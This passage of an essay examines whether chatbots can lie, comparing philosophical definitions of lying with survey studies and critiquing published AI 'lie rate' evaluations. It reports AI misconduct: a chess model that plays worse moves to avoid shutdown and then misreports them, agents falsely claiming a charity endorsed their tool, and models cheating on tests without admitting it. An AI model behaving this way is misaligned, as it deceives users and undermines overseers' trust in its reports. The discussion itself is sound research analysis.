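| Both | Yes, if it also makes a genuine statement | Nothing, because it meets both clauses |

The middle row plausibly describes some current models, and people's reasons for their answers matter most in that case. If people call such a model a liar because they imagine it wanted to fool them, they are wrong about the model, and their answers support the intent clause. If they know it had no such aim and call it a liar because it had the right information and stated the opposite, they may be right, and their answers count against the clause.

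It is also hard to tell which row a given model belongs in. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) reject several arguments that language models cannot have beliefs, but find that two early methods of measuring those beliefs failed to generalise in very basic ways. Survey participants can say what a machine would have to be like for them to call it a liar, but they are in no better position than researchers to tell whether a particular chatbot is like that.

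## Must a definition of lying follow ordinary usage?

Suppose someone ran all eight versions of the hotel experiment, and most people still said that the robot lied when it had neither a belief about Mary nor an intention to deceive the guest. An AI researcher could accept that result and keep using a definition that requires both, if a definition of lying may depart from ordinary usage. Most philosophers who write about lying think it should depart from it only for a good reason.

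### Why the burden falls on the reviser

In *The Definition of Lying*, Carson (2006) gave the argument that others have relied on since. Lying is an everyday concept, and moral questions about it come up in everyday life. Carson sees no compelling reason to revise or reject the concept, and thinks anyone who wants to do so must supply one. A definition should therefore agree with people's intuitions about what is and isn't a lie. He calls this agreement a "desideratum", which is weaker than a requirement because a good enough reason could outweigh it.

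Viebahn lists Don Fallis and Jennifer Saul among those who explicitly agree. Fallis (2009), in *What is Lying?*, gives two reasons for trusting intuitions about cases. If these intuitions were a poor guide to how people use words, people would have a lot of trouble communicating. It would also be surprising if people had developed a word like "lying" that picked out nothing important. Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, starts from the distinction between lying and merely misleading, which many people find natural, and uses it to clarify disputes in the philosophy of language.

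These reasons don't apply equally to every word. Arico and Fallis, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, concede that asking ordinary people what counts as aluminium would teach us little about aluminium. They think lying is different because it is part of the social world. When Kant condemned lying without defining it, he presumably meant what people ordinarily mean by the word. A philosopher who gives the word a new meaning and then finds that lying is sometimes permissible hasn't refuted Kant.

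This standard rules out some definitions, including Carson's own. Carson thinks that a liar must guarantee, at least implicitly, that the statement is true. Someone who says something she believes to be false and adds "but I am really bad with dates and times" has given no guarantee, so on his definition she isn't lying. The published version of *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* (2013) reports that everyday English speakers count such statements as lies, and concludes that a new definition is needed to capture common usage.

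In 2009 Fallis proposed that you lie if you state something you believe to be false while believing that the ordinary norm against doing so is in effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this definition implies that Mark Antony is lying when he ironically tells the Romans that Brutus is an honourable man. People don't ordinarily consider irony lying, so Fallis too had to revise his definition.

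A revised definition of lying can also serve the interests of whoever revises it. According to the Encyclopedia, the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius defined lying as violating the hearer's right to judge freely. He thought that children lack this right, so one can't lie to a child. Alan Donagan held that a lie must be freely told, so a witness who testifies falsely in fear for his life does not lie. Critics replied that such definitions excuse conduct that people would otherwise condemn. An AI company could similarly count a false statement as a lie only if the customer had a contractual right to the truth, and then claim that its chatbot had never lied.

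### When usage and theory disagree

None of these philosophers thinks that a definition must always follow ordinary usage. Fallis calls agreement with usage only one desideratum, alongside simplicity and theoretical usefulness. Viebahn describes the aim as a reflective equilibrium, in which theorists adjust their definitions to fit people's intuitions but may also discount an intuition that conflicts with others or has a misleading source.

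Research on implied falsehoods shows why some adjustment is necessary. If Ada's tomato crop has failed and she tells Bill, "I've got tomatoes coming out of my ears," she clearly wants him to believe that the crop was good, but she doesn't literally say so. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as lying. Weissman and Terkourafi (2019) gave participants 15 stories about speakers who implied something false, and participants judged the speaker to be lying in only two. This seemed to be good evidence that a lie has to be said outright.

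But some of the stories had not made the speaker's aim clear. When Wiegmann ran the study again in 2023, he added a version stating that the speaker wanted the hearer to believe the falsehood. The ratings rose for all 15 stories, and nine now fell clearly on the "lie" side of the scale. A theorist who had based a definition on the first answers would have drawn the line in the wrong place. The same could easily happen with stories about robots, where participants have to assume even more.

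### What the dissenters reject

Viebahn names two dissenters, Marta Dynel and Daniel Harris, but they reject rather different things.

Dynel's *A Web of Deceit* (2011) uses Paul Grice's theory of conversation to sort kinds of verbal deception. Harris quotes her warning against confusing what people call a bald-faced lie with "the concept of a lie approached theoretically". On her view, calling something a bald-faced lie doesn't make it a lie in the theorist's sense. Arico and Fallis compare this kind of position to saying that bald-faced lies are lies only in the way that decoy ducks are ducks.

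According to the Encyclopedia, her reason is that these speakers don't intend to communicate anything they believe is false, and may even be communicating something true. If Tony tells the police "I did not do it" despite overwhelming evidence, he may mean that they will never convict him. Fallis answers that Tony can mean that and still want the police to accept his denial for the purposes of the conversation.

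A defender of the traditional definition could also say that a "machine lie" is no more a lie than a decoy duck is a duck. But the comparison doesn't fit the survey very closely. Kneer asked whether Ken lied, not whether he had told a "machine lie", and most people said yes. Most people would presumably say no if asked whether a decoy is a duck.

Harris (2020), in *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies*, goes much further. He is replying to Andreas Stokke, who discusses the case of the student who denies cheating to a dean who has proof. Stokke finds it obvious that the student lied and builds a theory of assertion around that judgment. Harris doesn't dispute the judgment but doubts that it should carry much weight, because he sees no reason for a theory of lying to describe the ordinary concept at all. That concept could be inconsistent or miss distinctions that matter, and he thinks past attempts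 to analyse ordinary concepts have all failed dismally.

Harris would rather start from what a theory needs. A biologist who studies how the capacity for lying shaped the human mind may need one concept of lying, and a moral philosopher another. Someone who cares mainly about the spread of false beliefs has reason to separate ordinary lies from bald-faced ones, since a bald-faced lie can succeed without anyone believing it. Moral philosophers may not need the concept of lying at all if a broader concept of dishonesty lets them draw the distinctions they need. Harris cites Barber (2019), who argues in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* that moral philosophers have focused so much on comparing lying with misleading that they have overlooked the wider category of dishonest speech.

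Harris's case is weaker where it relies on the poor record of conceptual analysis. Fallis admits that there may be no concise definition that fits usage perfectly, but points out that some fit better than others. Harris is more convincing in claiming that different inquiries may need different concepts. This matters for AI, because a court and a laboratory could need quite different definitions of "lie".

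A definition that departs from ordinary usage can still have an intent clause. On Harris's account, to assert something is to intend the hearer to believe it, partly because she recognises that intention. If lying requires asserting in this sense, a machine without intentions can't lie. The survey answers wouldn't help someone who disagrees, because Harris has already said that they count for little.

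Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, objects to surveys more directly while challenging the distinction between lying and misleading. Viebahn illustrates the distinction with a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he was killed soon afterwards. "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be misleading, though most people wouldn't call it a lie. Leth replies that evidence about what people call a lie is irrelevant, because the question is whether there are good reasons to make the distinction. If both answers aim to give the woman a false belief, Leth sees no moral difference between them.

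Counting people's answers doesn't supply a reason to adopt a definition, but Leth's view is too strong if Fallis is right that people tend to keep words that pick out something important. In that case, if people draw a distinction, there is reason to look for its purpose before abandoning it.

### Defining assertion by what it does

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) is a good example of defining a speech act without following ordinary usage. Almotahari asks whether language models can make assertions, and reserves the word "assertion" for speech that serves to pass on knowledge in a particularly direct way, with the speaker giving her word as part of a joint inquiry. This is partly a decision about terminology, as Almotahari acknowledges, and partly an assumption that such a kind of speech exists. If someone else used the word more widely, Almotahari would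 find another name for the narrower kind.

Almotahari distrusts ordinary descriptions because they are so permissive. People say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold or that a printer "says" it is low on ink. Such talk is as acceptable as calling a tomato a vegetable, but it groups thermostats with people, whose behavior has a very different explanation.

The argument that language models can't assert starts from the claim that a speaker must be able to cooperate in order to pass on knowledge by giving her word. Cooperating means taking proper account of what the hearer wants from the conversation, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. In a joint project that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives such respect owes it in return. You owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walk away while she is in mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser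 tab while it is answering. On this argument, the chatbot therefore wasn't showing you discursive respect, and chatbots can't make assertions because they can't show it.

The step about the browser tab rests on an ordinary judgment. Almotahari sets aside what people say about machines, but then relies on a "widely shared understanding" of how people may treat them. Some people don't fully share it, because they feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari likens them to players who feel uncomfortable hurting a dog in a video game, though they know it isn't real. The comparison may well be right, but a survey could test it.

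One might also doubt that respect and obligation must go together in this way. Perhaps a system could keep careful track of what you want to know, and you would still owe it nothing because nothing you did could harm it. Almotahari answers that such a system would lack what matters about respect, including respect's power to create an obligation. That may not persuade readers who care mainly about whether the information reaches them.

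The philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, whom Almotahari discusses, make the opposing case by asking why, if an airport employee's loudspeaker announcement is an assertion, the same announcement from a computer isn't one. Passengers learn about their flights either way. A definition of assertion that covers both announcements would be more useful than Almotahari's for studying how false announcements send people to the wrong gate, though Almotahari's may be better for studying what it is to give one's word. Whether chatbots can lie could then depend on which concept of assertion a researcher builds into the definition of lying, and a poll would not settle which one to use.

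### Whether Carson's argument reaches machines

People have long accused one another of lying, and much is at stake when they do. An accused person can reply that she thought her statement was true, and her accuser then has to withdraw the charge or explain why he doesn't believe her. People therefore have a lot of practice in telling lies from mistakes, which is a good reason to defer to how they use the word "lying" about each other.

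People have had far less practice applying the word "lie" to machines. A customer may say that a chatbot lied, meaning only that it was wrong, while her friend thinks she means that it knew its answer was false. The two may never notice the misunderstanding, so Fallis's point about communication gives less support for following ordinary usage when the speaker is a machine. His other point, about words that pick out something important, is also weaker for machines. People developed the word "lie" for speakers who usually have a belief, a motive and a reputation to lose. They seldom had to decide which of these mattered, but a machine may have only one of them.

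On the other hand, a case can be new without being unclear. People could say that someone had lied by email before there was a settled practice of saying so. If the ordinary rule is that a liar asserts something she disbelieves, it covers any speaker that does this, human or machine. But email changed only the means of communication, and the sender was still human. The rule requires both a belief and an assertion, and people disagree about whether a chatbot has beliefs or makes assertions at all.

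Carson's argument therefore applies more strongly to a researcher who would drop the belief clause for everyone because of what people say about chatbots. That researcher would be revising a settled concept and would need a good reason. Proposing a definition for machines alone requires less justification, because there is little settled usage to revise yet. But this also somewhat weakens the argument from machine lies, which assumes that people apply "lie" correctly to machines. Their long experience with human liars does not establish that they do.

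Usage may settle in time. Fallis says he aims to determine how people in his own culture use the word "lie", and that use may change as chatbots become common. If people eventually call every chatbot error a lie, and understand one another when they do, Carson's argument will begin to support that usage. Researchers will have helped shape the outcome, because readers learn how to talk about these systems partly from published reports.

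### Carnap's four tests

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a procedure, which he called explication, for replacing a vague everyday concept with a better one. One of his examples was "fish". People once counted whales as fish because they live in the sea and swim. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales, and could then say much more that was true of all fish. Carnap thought the new concept was a better tool for zoology, not a more correct account of what people had meant all along.

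A good explication should meet four criteria. It should be similar enough to the old concept to serve in most of the same cases, though it may differ considerably. It should be exact, with clear rules for applying it. It should be fruitful, which for a scientific concept means helping to state many general truths. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow. Fallis's criteria of common usage, simplicity and theoretical usefulness are close to these, but Fallis is looking for the definition that best captures usage, while Carnap was willing to give up a good deal of similarity for fruitfulness.

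Here are two simple definitions of a chatbot lie, judged by these tests:

| Test | Any false statement | Any statement that the chatbot represents as false |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Counts honest mistakes as lies | Excludes honest mistakes |
| Exactness | Requires only a check of the facts | Requires an agreed way to find out what the chatbot represents as false |
| Fruitfulness | Groups together errors with different causes | May help to predict which errors better information would correct |
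| Simplicity | Simpler | More complicated |

Surveys are relevant to how similar a definition is to ordinary usage. Arico and Fallis report the average ratings from Coleman and Kay's 1981 study of human speakers, on a scale where 7 meant that a statement was very surely a lie. A false statement averaged 6.96 when the speaker believed it was false and meant to deceive. Statements made without an intention to deceive averaged 4.70, and those that the speaker did not believe to be false averaged 3.48, which is below the midpoint. A definition that ignores what the speaker believes is therefore further from ordinary judgments about people than one that ignores what the speaker intends, but nobody has matching figures for machines.

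The gradual decline in these ratings suggests that the ordinary concept may have no sharp boundary. Arico and Fallis allow that people could judge whether something is a lie by how closely it resembles typical lies, instead of by a list of necessary conditions. If they do, any exact definition will misclassify some cases, and the researcher has to decide which misclassifications matter least.

Joshua Shepherd and James Justus argued in 2015 that this kind of survey can help prepare for an explication. It can show what people mean by the old concept, and where they are vague or subject to bias. Leth's objection has less force against this use of surveys. Even if what people say doesn't determine whether a distinction is worth making, we need to know what they say to judge how far a new definition departs from it.

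A different survey could test how readers misunderstand a technical definition. Researchers could tell half the participants that a chatbot "lied" in 5 per cent of its conversations, and the other half that it "stated something it represented as false". They could then ask both groups whether the chatbot knew the truth and whether it was trying to fool anyone. If people who read "lied" were much more likely to infer an intention to deceive, researchers who leave intent out of their definition would know that the word was misleading their readers. Kneer's question can't show this, because he told participants about the robot's mind and then asked whether the word applied, while readers of a technical report see the word and have to infer what was in the machine's mind.

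Ordinary people's judgments can't show whether a definition of lying is fruitful. Suppose a hotel's chatbot keeps telling guests that the pool is closed when it is open. If the chatbot has the wrong opening hours, correcting them should solve the problem. If it has the right hours and contradicts them, giving it the right hours again will change nothing. The second definition in the table separates these cases, so it could help the hotel predict what will work. To find out whether it does, someone has to change the records and see what the chatbot tells the next guest, rather than ask guests whether it lied. Similarly, Smolin and Wilder had to question language models to learn whether a single degree of belief could predict their answers about a patient.

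A definition can do well on this test whatever people think of it. If a measure of what a model represents as true predicted its behaviour, that would be a reason to keep something like the belief clause, even if surveys showed that most people would call a machine a liar when it didn't meet that clause. If no measure of intention predicted anything more, researchers could reasonably leave the intent clause out of a definition for machines, even if people often said the machine meant to deceive.

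### Changing the subject

Critics of explication usually complain that it answers a different question from the one people asked. In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson compared it to offering a physiology textbook to a man who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Stokke makes a version of this complaint in response to Dynel. Harris quotes him as saying that anyone who denies that bald-faced lies are lies is talking about a subclass of what people ordinarily call lies.

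Harris sees no harm in a word having several meanings, as long as nobody confuses them. Mathematicians, for example, sometimes call the lines of a proof "assertions". If a researcher wants to know when a model contradicts its own information, a definition of "lie" that picks out those cases still addresses the original question.

The reply works as long as everyone who reads the results knows the definition. But a customer who asks whether a chatbot lied to her is using the word in its ordinary sense, and she will understand the answer that way. Suppose the developer defines a lie as any false statement, gives the chatbot better records, and reports that it now lies half as often. The customer may conclude that the chatbot has become less willing to deceive her, when it has only become better informed. If the developer had counted only statements that the chatbot internally represented as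 false, the report would come closer to answering her question, but she still wouldn't know whether the chatbot was trying to deceive her.

The moral conclusions that people draw about lying don't automatically carry over either. Many people think lying is wrong because it betrays the hearer's trust, or because it is an attempt to control what she believes. Neither reason applies to a chatbot that repeats an out-of-date timetable, so a researcher whose technical definition counts the chatbot's answer as a lie has to argue separately that the answer is dishonest.

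## Does the everyday word do a different job from a technical term?

On the practical-concept view, the everyday word "lie" exists to help people decide how to respond to a speaker. A customer who asks whether a chatbot lied to her is usually making a decision, such as whether to believe its next answer or whom to complain to. People who call a statement a lie blame the speaker, withdraw trust and demand an explanation. If this view is right, surveys of how people use the word would show how they will treat machines, but not what a researcher should measure.

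Kneer comes close to this view. He grants that robots may lack intentions by demanding philosophical standards, but thinks this matters little in practice, because people's everyday ideas about minds determine how they judge and interact with robots. That is a claim about behaviour, and one can accept it and still define lying so that his robot didn't lie. Similarly, walkers who think grass snakes are venomous will avoid them, so a park that wants to predict where people walk should find out what they believe about snakes, though it shouldn't rely on those beliefs to learn which snakes are venomous. The practical-concept view goes further, because it holds that people use the word "lie" correctly if the accusation serves its purpose.

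Willison defended "lie" as a warning to new users, and the word probably does make them more careful, but perhaps about the wrong answers. People expect liars to lie when they have something to gain, so a user who thinks of a chatbot as a liar might check its answers about its maker's products but not about a museum's opening hours, even though it could easily be wrong about both.

### Does seeing a mind in a machine shift the blame?

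In the hotel experiment, people blamed the robot as much as the human, but Kneer didn't vary what the robot could understand. Kneer and Stuart (2021) varied this in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*. They returned to Jarvis, the robot that manages potato fields. This time, Jarvis uses a new fertiliser despite knowing of a 20 per cent risk that it will pollute the groundwater.

The simplest version of Jarvis has concepts such as potato and dollar, but not pollution or human health. A more advanced version also understands pollution and human health, can hold a conversation, and forms hypotheses about what people are thinking, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. The most advanced version also has something like emotions, having learned "distress" from low batteries and hot motors. In half of the stories many people fall ill, and in the other half nobody does. Kneer and Stuart recruited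 374 people in the United States and kept 347, each of whom read one of the six stories. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether Jarvis knew it was putting people's health at risk, whether it acted wrongly and how much blame it deserved. They then answered similar questions about the company that owned it.

Participants rated the simplest robot much lower on knowledge and blame than either of the other two (p < .001). The robot's sophistication accounted for roughly 35 per cent of the variation in knowledge ratings and 13 per cent in blame ratings. Adding emotions made no significant difference, and participants thought the action about equally wrong whichever robot did it. Whether anyone fell ill also had no significant effect on how much they blamed the robot, so the inverse outcome effect from the earlier fertiliser study did not reappear.

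Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a robot once it has theory of mind. Their stories can't show this, because the second robot has not only theory of mind but also conversation and the concepts of pollution and health, all of which the first lacks. Participants may have thought that a robot with no concept of human health couldn't know it was endangering people's health.

They also conclude that people move blame from the company to a more sophisticated robot. Participants did think the company less reckless, and its choice less wrong, when it used either of the more advanced robots. But the difference in blame fell just short of significance (p = .055) and accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation. Even a clear difference might not mean that people were moving blame to the robot, because leaving the fields to a machine that doesn't know what pollution is seems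 more careless than leaving them to one that does.

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo looked for the same shift in three studies published in PLOS ONE. In the first, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software labelling pictures of black people as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind the AI had, then divided 100 per cent of the responsibility between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived mind on a 7-point scale was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 percentage points less for the company. The programmer's and the government's shares didn't fall significantly.

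In the second study, 163 participants read about an AI that had unfairly distributed vaccines or censored news. Some also read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog, and they blamed it about 0.7 points out of 7 more than those who did not. This time participants rated each party separately, and blame for the other parties did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly.

In the third, 101 people read about a video service that showed violent clips to a three-year-old, and again divided 100 per cent. Giving the AI a name, a guitar and the ability to make intentional decisions raised its share and lowered the company's. Both results were only just significant on a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would give p-values of nearly .09.

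When people have to divide a fixed total of blame, any extra blame for the AI must reduce someone else's share. When they could blame everyone as much as they liked, they blamed the AI more and the company no less. So the evidence is fairly good that people blame a machine more if they see a mind in it, but only weak that its makers get less blame as a result. Joo also notes that the AI got less blame than the humans throughout.

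The worry that makers could escape blame is still reasonable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, warns that companies could avoid blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Kneer worries that people who use lying robots for deceptive marketing or political smears may get less blame than they deserve, and suggests considering laws against some uses.

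People can blame an AI more without trusting it less. In Joo's second study, describing the AI as a person raised blame but did not change how much participants trusted it. *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), an earlier version of Zhan and colleagues' survey report, found that after ChatGPT gave people an answer they considered deceptive, just over 54 per cent went on using it as before, 39 per cent used it less and 7 per cent stopped. Many of them probably meant by "deceptive" only that the answer was oversimplified or out of date, which is little reason to give up a useful tool.

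Neither Joo nor Kneer and Stuart asked whether a machine had lied, but their results still matter to the practical-concept view. People blamed Jarvis far less when it seemed not to understand the danger. If the word "lie" exists to guide blame, its definition has to separate speakers who knew the truth from speakers who didn't, as the belief clause does. The practical-concept view would then still require asking what is inside the machine, even though it may seem to avoid that question.

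### Who owes the hearer an answer?

Someone accused of lying is also expected to reply, and it isn't obvious who should reply for a chatbot. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* starts from the familiar problem that philosophers call a responsibility gap. When a self-driving car kills someone, there may be nobody to hold responsible, because perhaps nobody controlled or could have foreseen what it did.

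Speech creates a more personal version of the gap. If a neighbour tells you that the bank is open on Sundays, she commits to you, not to the public at large, that this is true and that she has a reason for saying it. Löhr finds it hard to make sense of an assertion without a commitment of this kind, yet a chatbot doesn't seem able to owe anyone anything.

A common solution is to say that the company speaks through the chatbot, as a hotel might speak through its robot receptionist. Löhr accepts this for simple cases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you the apology. But suppose a future Alexa needs a year to learn its owner's habits, as the manual explains. You tell it to turn on the oven at six and come home to a cold dinner. Amazon's technician finds no fault, because the device is still learning. Löhr argues that Amazon has sold you a working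 product and isn't answerable for this failure, and that the engineers couldn't have predicted it.

According to Löhr, either chatbots don't really speak, and we have no words for what they do, or we must broaden the notion of responsibility so that a chatbot can bear some of it. Löhr prefers the second option.

The oven example doesn't quite establish the gap, though. A trainee receptionist is still learning too, and a hotel that puts one on the front desk apologises to guests for the trainee's mistakes, since inexperience excuses the trainee but not the hotel. Löhr would point out that the hotel can ask its trainee what went wrong, whereas Amazon can't find out why Alexa failed. But Amazon chose to sell a product whose mistakes it can't explain, so its inability to explain them seems a poor reason to excuse it.

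Butlin and Viebahn, whom Löhr quotes, argue that a chatbot has no interests, so losing credibility isn't bad for it. A notion of responsibility broad enough to include chatbots therefore couldn't rely on loss of credibility as a sanction. Perhaps it could require only that the chatbot correct itself and take account of the correction later.

Neither option settles how to define a machine lie. If chatbots don't speak, they can't lie. If they do speak and are answerable for what they say, we still have to tell their lies from their mistakes. The neighbour owes you an apology even if she was honestly wrong about the bank, but she lied only if she knew it was closed.

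### When researchers publish a lie rate

A defender of the practical-concept view could let customers keep the everyday word and have researchers use a technical term defined by explication. But researchers often use the everyday word when they publish their findings, and readers understand it in its ordinary sense.

A good example is *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in August 2026. They put freely available language models into 12 kinds of situation designed to provoke lying. Under the heading "How frequently do models lie?", they report "lie rates" of 20.1 per cent for Qwen3-235B and 41.7 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B.

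They define a lie as knowingly saying something false. To apply this definition, they first asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer. They then asked again under pressure, such as a threat or a role to play, and looked for a contradiction. Finally, another model, GPT-5, judged the doubtful cases using all the evidence. About a quarter of the labels changed at this stage.

The instructions for the judge don't match the definition. They exclude honest mistakes, but they list evasion, omission and technically true but misleading information as kinds of lie. They also tell the judge "do NOT infer intent", although they define omission as deliberately leaving something out. A general reader who sees only the lie rate may therefore infer a good deal that nobody established:

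| What a reader may infer | What Hopkins and colleagues checked |
|---|---|
| The model said something false | Usually this, but the judge's rules also cover some true or missing statements |
| It knew the truth when it answered | Whether it had answered a neutral question differently |
| It wanted to fool someone | Not checked |
| It would often do this to ordinary users | Not checked, since the situations were designed to provoke lies |

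The left-hand column is partly a guess, because Kneer's survey couldn't show what readers infer from the word alone.

The rate also combines very different behaviours. In one situation, a chess-playing model is told in its instructions that it will be permanently shut down if its rating gets too high. It gives a worse move than it gave without the warning, and sticks to that move when asked whether it was the best available. Most people would probably recognise this as dishonest.

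In another case, examples teach the model that a star marks the right answer. It then picks a starred wrong answer and justifies the choice without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues count this as lying about its reasoning, but acknowledge that the model may have no access to what made it choose, in which case it "conceals nothing". They also allow that some of the other supposed lies may be reflexes, or that a model playing a company spokesman may hold different beliefs while playing the part.

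A model's overall rate of "lying" depends heavily on how many situations of each kind the researchers include. Every model had a rate above 76 per cent when the situation encouraged it to hide its abilities, but rates stayed below about 32 per cent when the situation tempted it to agree with a user. The figure of 41.7 per cent therefore does not mean that models tell two lies in every five ordinary conversations.

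Hopkins and colleagues remark that in the factual cases something has gone wrong, whether one calls it lying or inconsistency. That is a reasonable view for an engineer who wants to fix the model, but a customer deciding whom to blame has more reason to care which it was.

Other publishers use the everyday word "lie" and also bring in the everyday consequences of lying. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* tells general readers that even the most advanced models "frequently lie when prompted to do so". Scale Labs' *MASK* page, which presents the same test, warns that lying systems could expose their owners to legal liability for misrepresentation. The test checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, but an owner's liability presumably depends on more than that.

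### What evaluators could write instead

The easiest remedy is to state a definition, but Hopkins and colleagues did so, and their judge's rules still departed from it. Definitions also tend to get lost when others repeat the results. Something similar happened with "cheating". In evaluations, NIST, the US standards institute, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. Britain's AI Security Institute found that models often described their cheating as allowed, and suggested that they may have genuinely misunderstood. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the British tests by saying that most models "would not admit it when asked", which implies that the models knew they had cheated.

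Another remedy is to avoid the word "lie". *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage, looks for "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements that a model believes to be false, and expressly leaves out deceptive intent. This term is much clearer than "lies", though the paper still uses a word for lies in its title and refers to catching "deception" in its subtitle.

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a harder case, in which AI agents with a shared chat and their own computers were promoting a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits. The charity Heifer International turned the tool down, but the agents later emailed other organisations saying that Heifer had endorsed it. One agent's notes contained both the rejection and another agent's claim of "social proof". Tekofsky found no stated plan to lie and avoided the word, writing instead of "self-serving falsehoods".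 But "self-serving" also hints at a motive, so it may leave readers with much the same impression as "lying" would.

Some evidence suggests that wording matters less than critics suppose. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most read articles about AI that either used humanlike language, such as saying that models "think", or replaced it with phrases about mechanisms. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Across the two technologies described, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on these rankings.

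This doesn't show that "lied" is harmless. The articles were neutral explainers and contained no accusations against any system. A separate group read alarming articles about the dangers of AI, which affected their views of its impact on society but barely changed their rankings of users and developers, so those rankings may be hard to change with any single reading. Replacing "stated a falsehood" with "lied" also changes the meaning of the sentence, not only its style.

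The best remedy is probably to report belief and intent separately, because they matter for different decisions. To judge whether correcting its chatbot's records will help, a hotel needs to know what the chatbot represented as true. A guest who wonders whether the chatbot was trying to get rid of her needs to know about its aims. Separate reports take more space than a single percentage, and evaluators will often have no measure of intent. But writing "intent: not tested" would at least stop readers from assuming that somebody had tested it. For the model that followed the star, evaluators could write that it chose the marked answer and left the star out of its explanation, and that nobody knows whether it could have mentioned the star.

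## How do technical definitions of AI lying fare against ordinary judgments?

Evaluators must decide which statements count as lies before they can report that a model lied, and AI researchers define lying in quite different ways. Some definitions require the speaker to hold a belief, and some don't. Researchers' definitions of deception differ in the same way, but deception needs separate treatment because a lie can fail to deceive anyone and a speaker can deceive without saying anything false.

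### Three definitions of lying

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines AI lying without reference to what the system believes. An AI system's statement is a lie if it is false and "strategically selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit", with little or no pressure towards making it true. Under this definition, a used-car sales chatbot would be lying if it falsely said that a car had had one previous owner because saying so sells cars, however it internally represented the car's history. The ordinary blunders of GPT-3, then still a leading language model, were not lies under this definition, because nothing had selected them for their effect.

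They suggest a more precise test in a footnote. It considers many situations that differ slightly from the actual one, either in the facts or in what the system has learned. The system lied if, across these situations, its statement varies closely with what benefits the system and hardly at all with the facts. The car chatbot meets this test because it would say "one owner" about a car that had had four, and would switch to "two owners" if buyers preferred that.

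Evans and colleagues acknowledge that people normally use "lie" for an intentional falsehood that the speaker doesn't believe. They depart from this usage because it was unclear how to ascribe beliefs to most AI systems, and because a falsehood does the same harm whether or not it is a lie in this sense. They also note that people with self-serving biases show a weak form of the same pattern, and don't want to call all such people liars.

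*Did you lie?* keeps the belief clause, defining lying in its main text as making a false statement while believing it to be false, though its instructions to the judging model also cover statements that happen to be true. The model must hold the belief in the context where it makes the statement. Some earlier work counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context. By that looser standard, a chatbot that states the refund policy correctly one day and incorrectly the next would be lying, even if its belief had changed in between.

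Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, add an incentive. They describe lying as knowingly producing falsehoods to achieve some further objective, and contrast it with hallucination, which is unintentional. What they measure is simpler. P(truth) is the probability that the model gives a correct answer, and

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

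The "lying intent" in the formula comes from the prompt. The researchers either tell the model to lie or give it a role, such as a salesperson, in which lying would be useful. If a model answers 95 per cent of questions correctly when asked neutrally and 10 per cent correctly under such a prompt, its hallucination rate is 5 per cent and its lying rate is 90 per cent. But a model that knew very little might get 30 per cent right when asked neutrally and 25 per cent right when told to lie. Its lying rate would be 75 per cent, although it would have got most of those questions wrong anyway. The definition therefore works only for questions the model can answer, and in one experiment Huan and colleagues kept only questions on which the model hallucinated less than 10 per cent of the time.

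Many of their prompts are direct instructions to lie, for example about the capital of Australia. A model that answers "Sydney" has presumably contradicted its own information, but it has given the user what they asked for. People rarely ask each other for lies outside party games, and nobody seems to have asked survey participants whether answers to such requests are lies.

The experiments do give some reason to separate lying from honest answering. When told to lie, a small Llama model favoured false answers such as Sydney and Melbourne in its middle layers while processing the formatting markers just before its reply. It did not use the markers this way when it answered truthfully. Disabling 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, reduced its false answers to about the normal rate of hallucination.

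### Definitions of deception

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the example of a feint in sport, which deceives an opponent without words. Definitions of AI deception therefore focus more on the person being deceived than definitions of lying do.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception entirely by its effect on the person who receives the statement. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think about it. Suppose a voter puts the chance that a policy will raise rents at 50 per cent, and would put it at 70 per cent under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that moves her to 80 per cent isn't deceptive, because she ends up 10 points away instead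 of 20. One that moves her to 95 per cent leaves her 25 points away, so it is deceptive even if every word of it is true.

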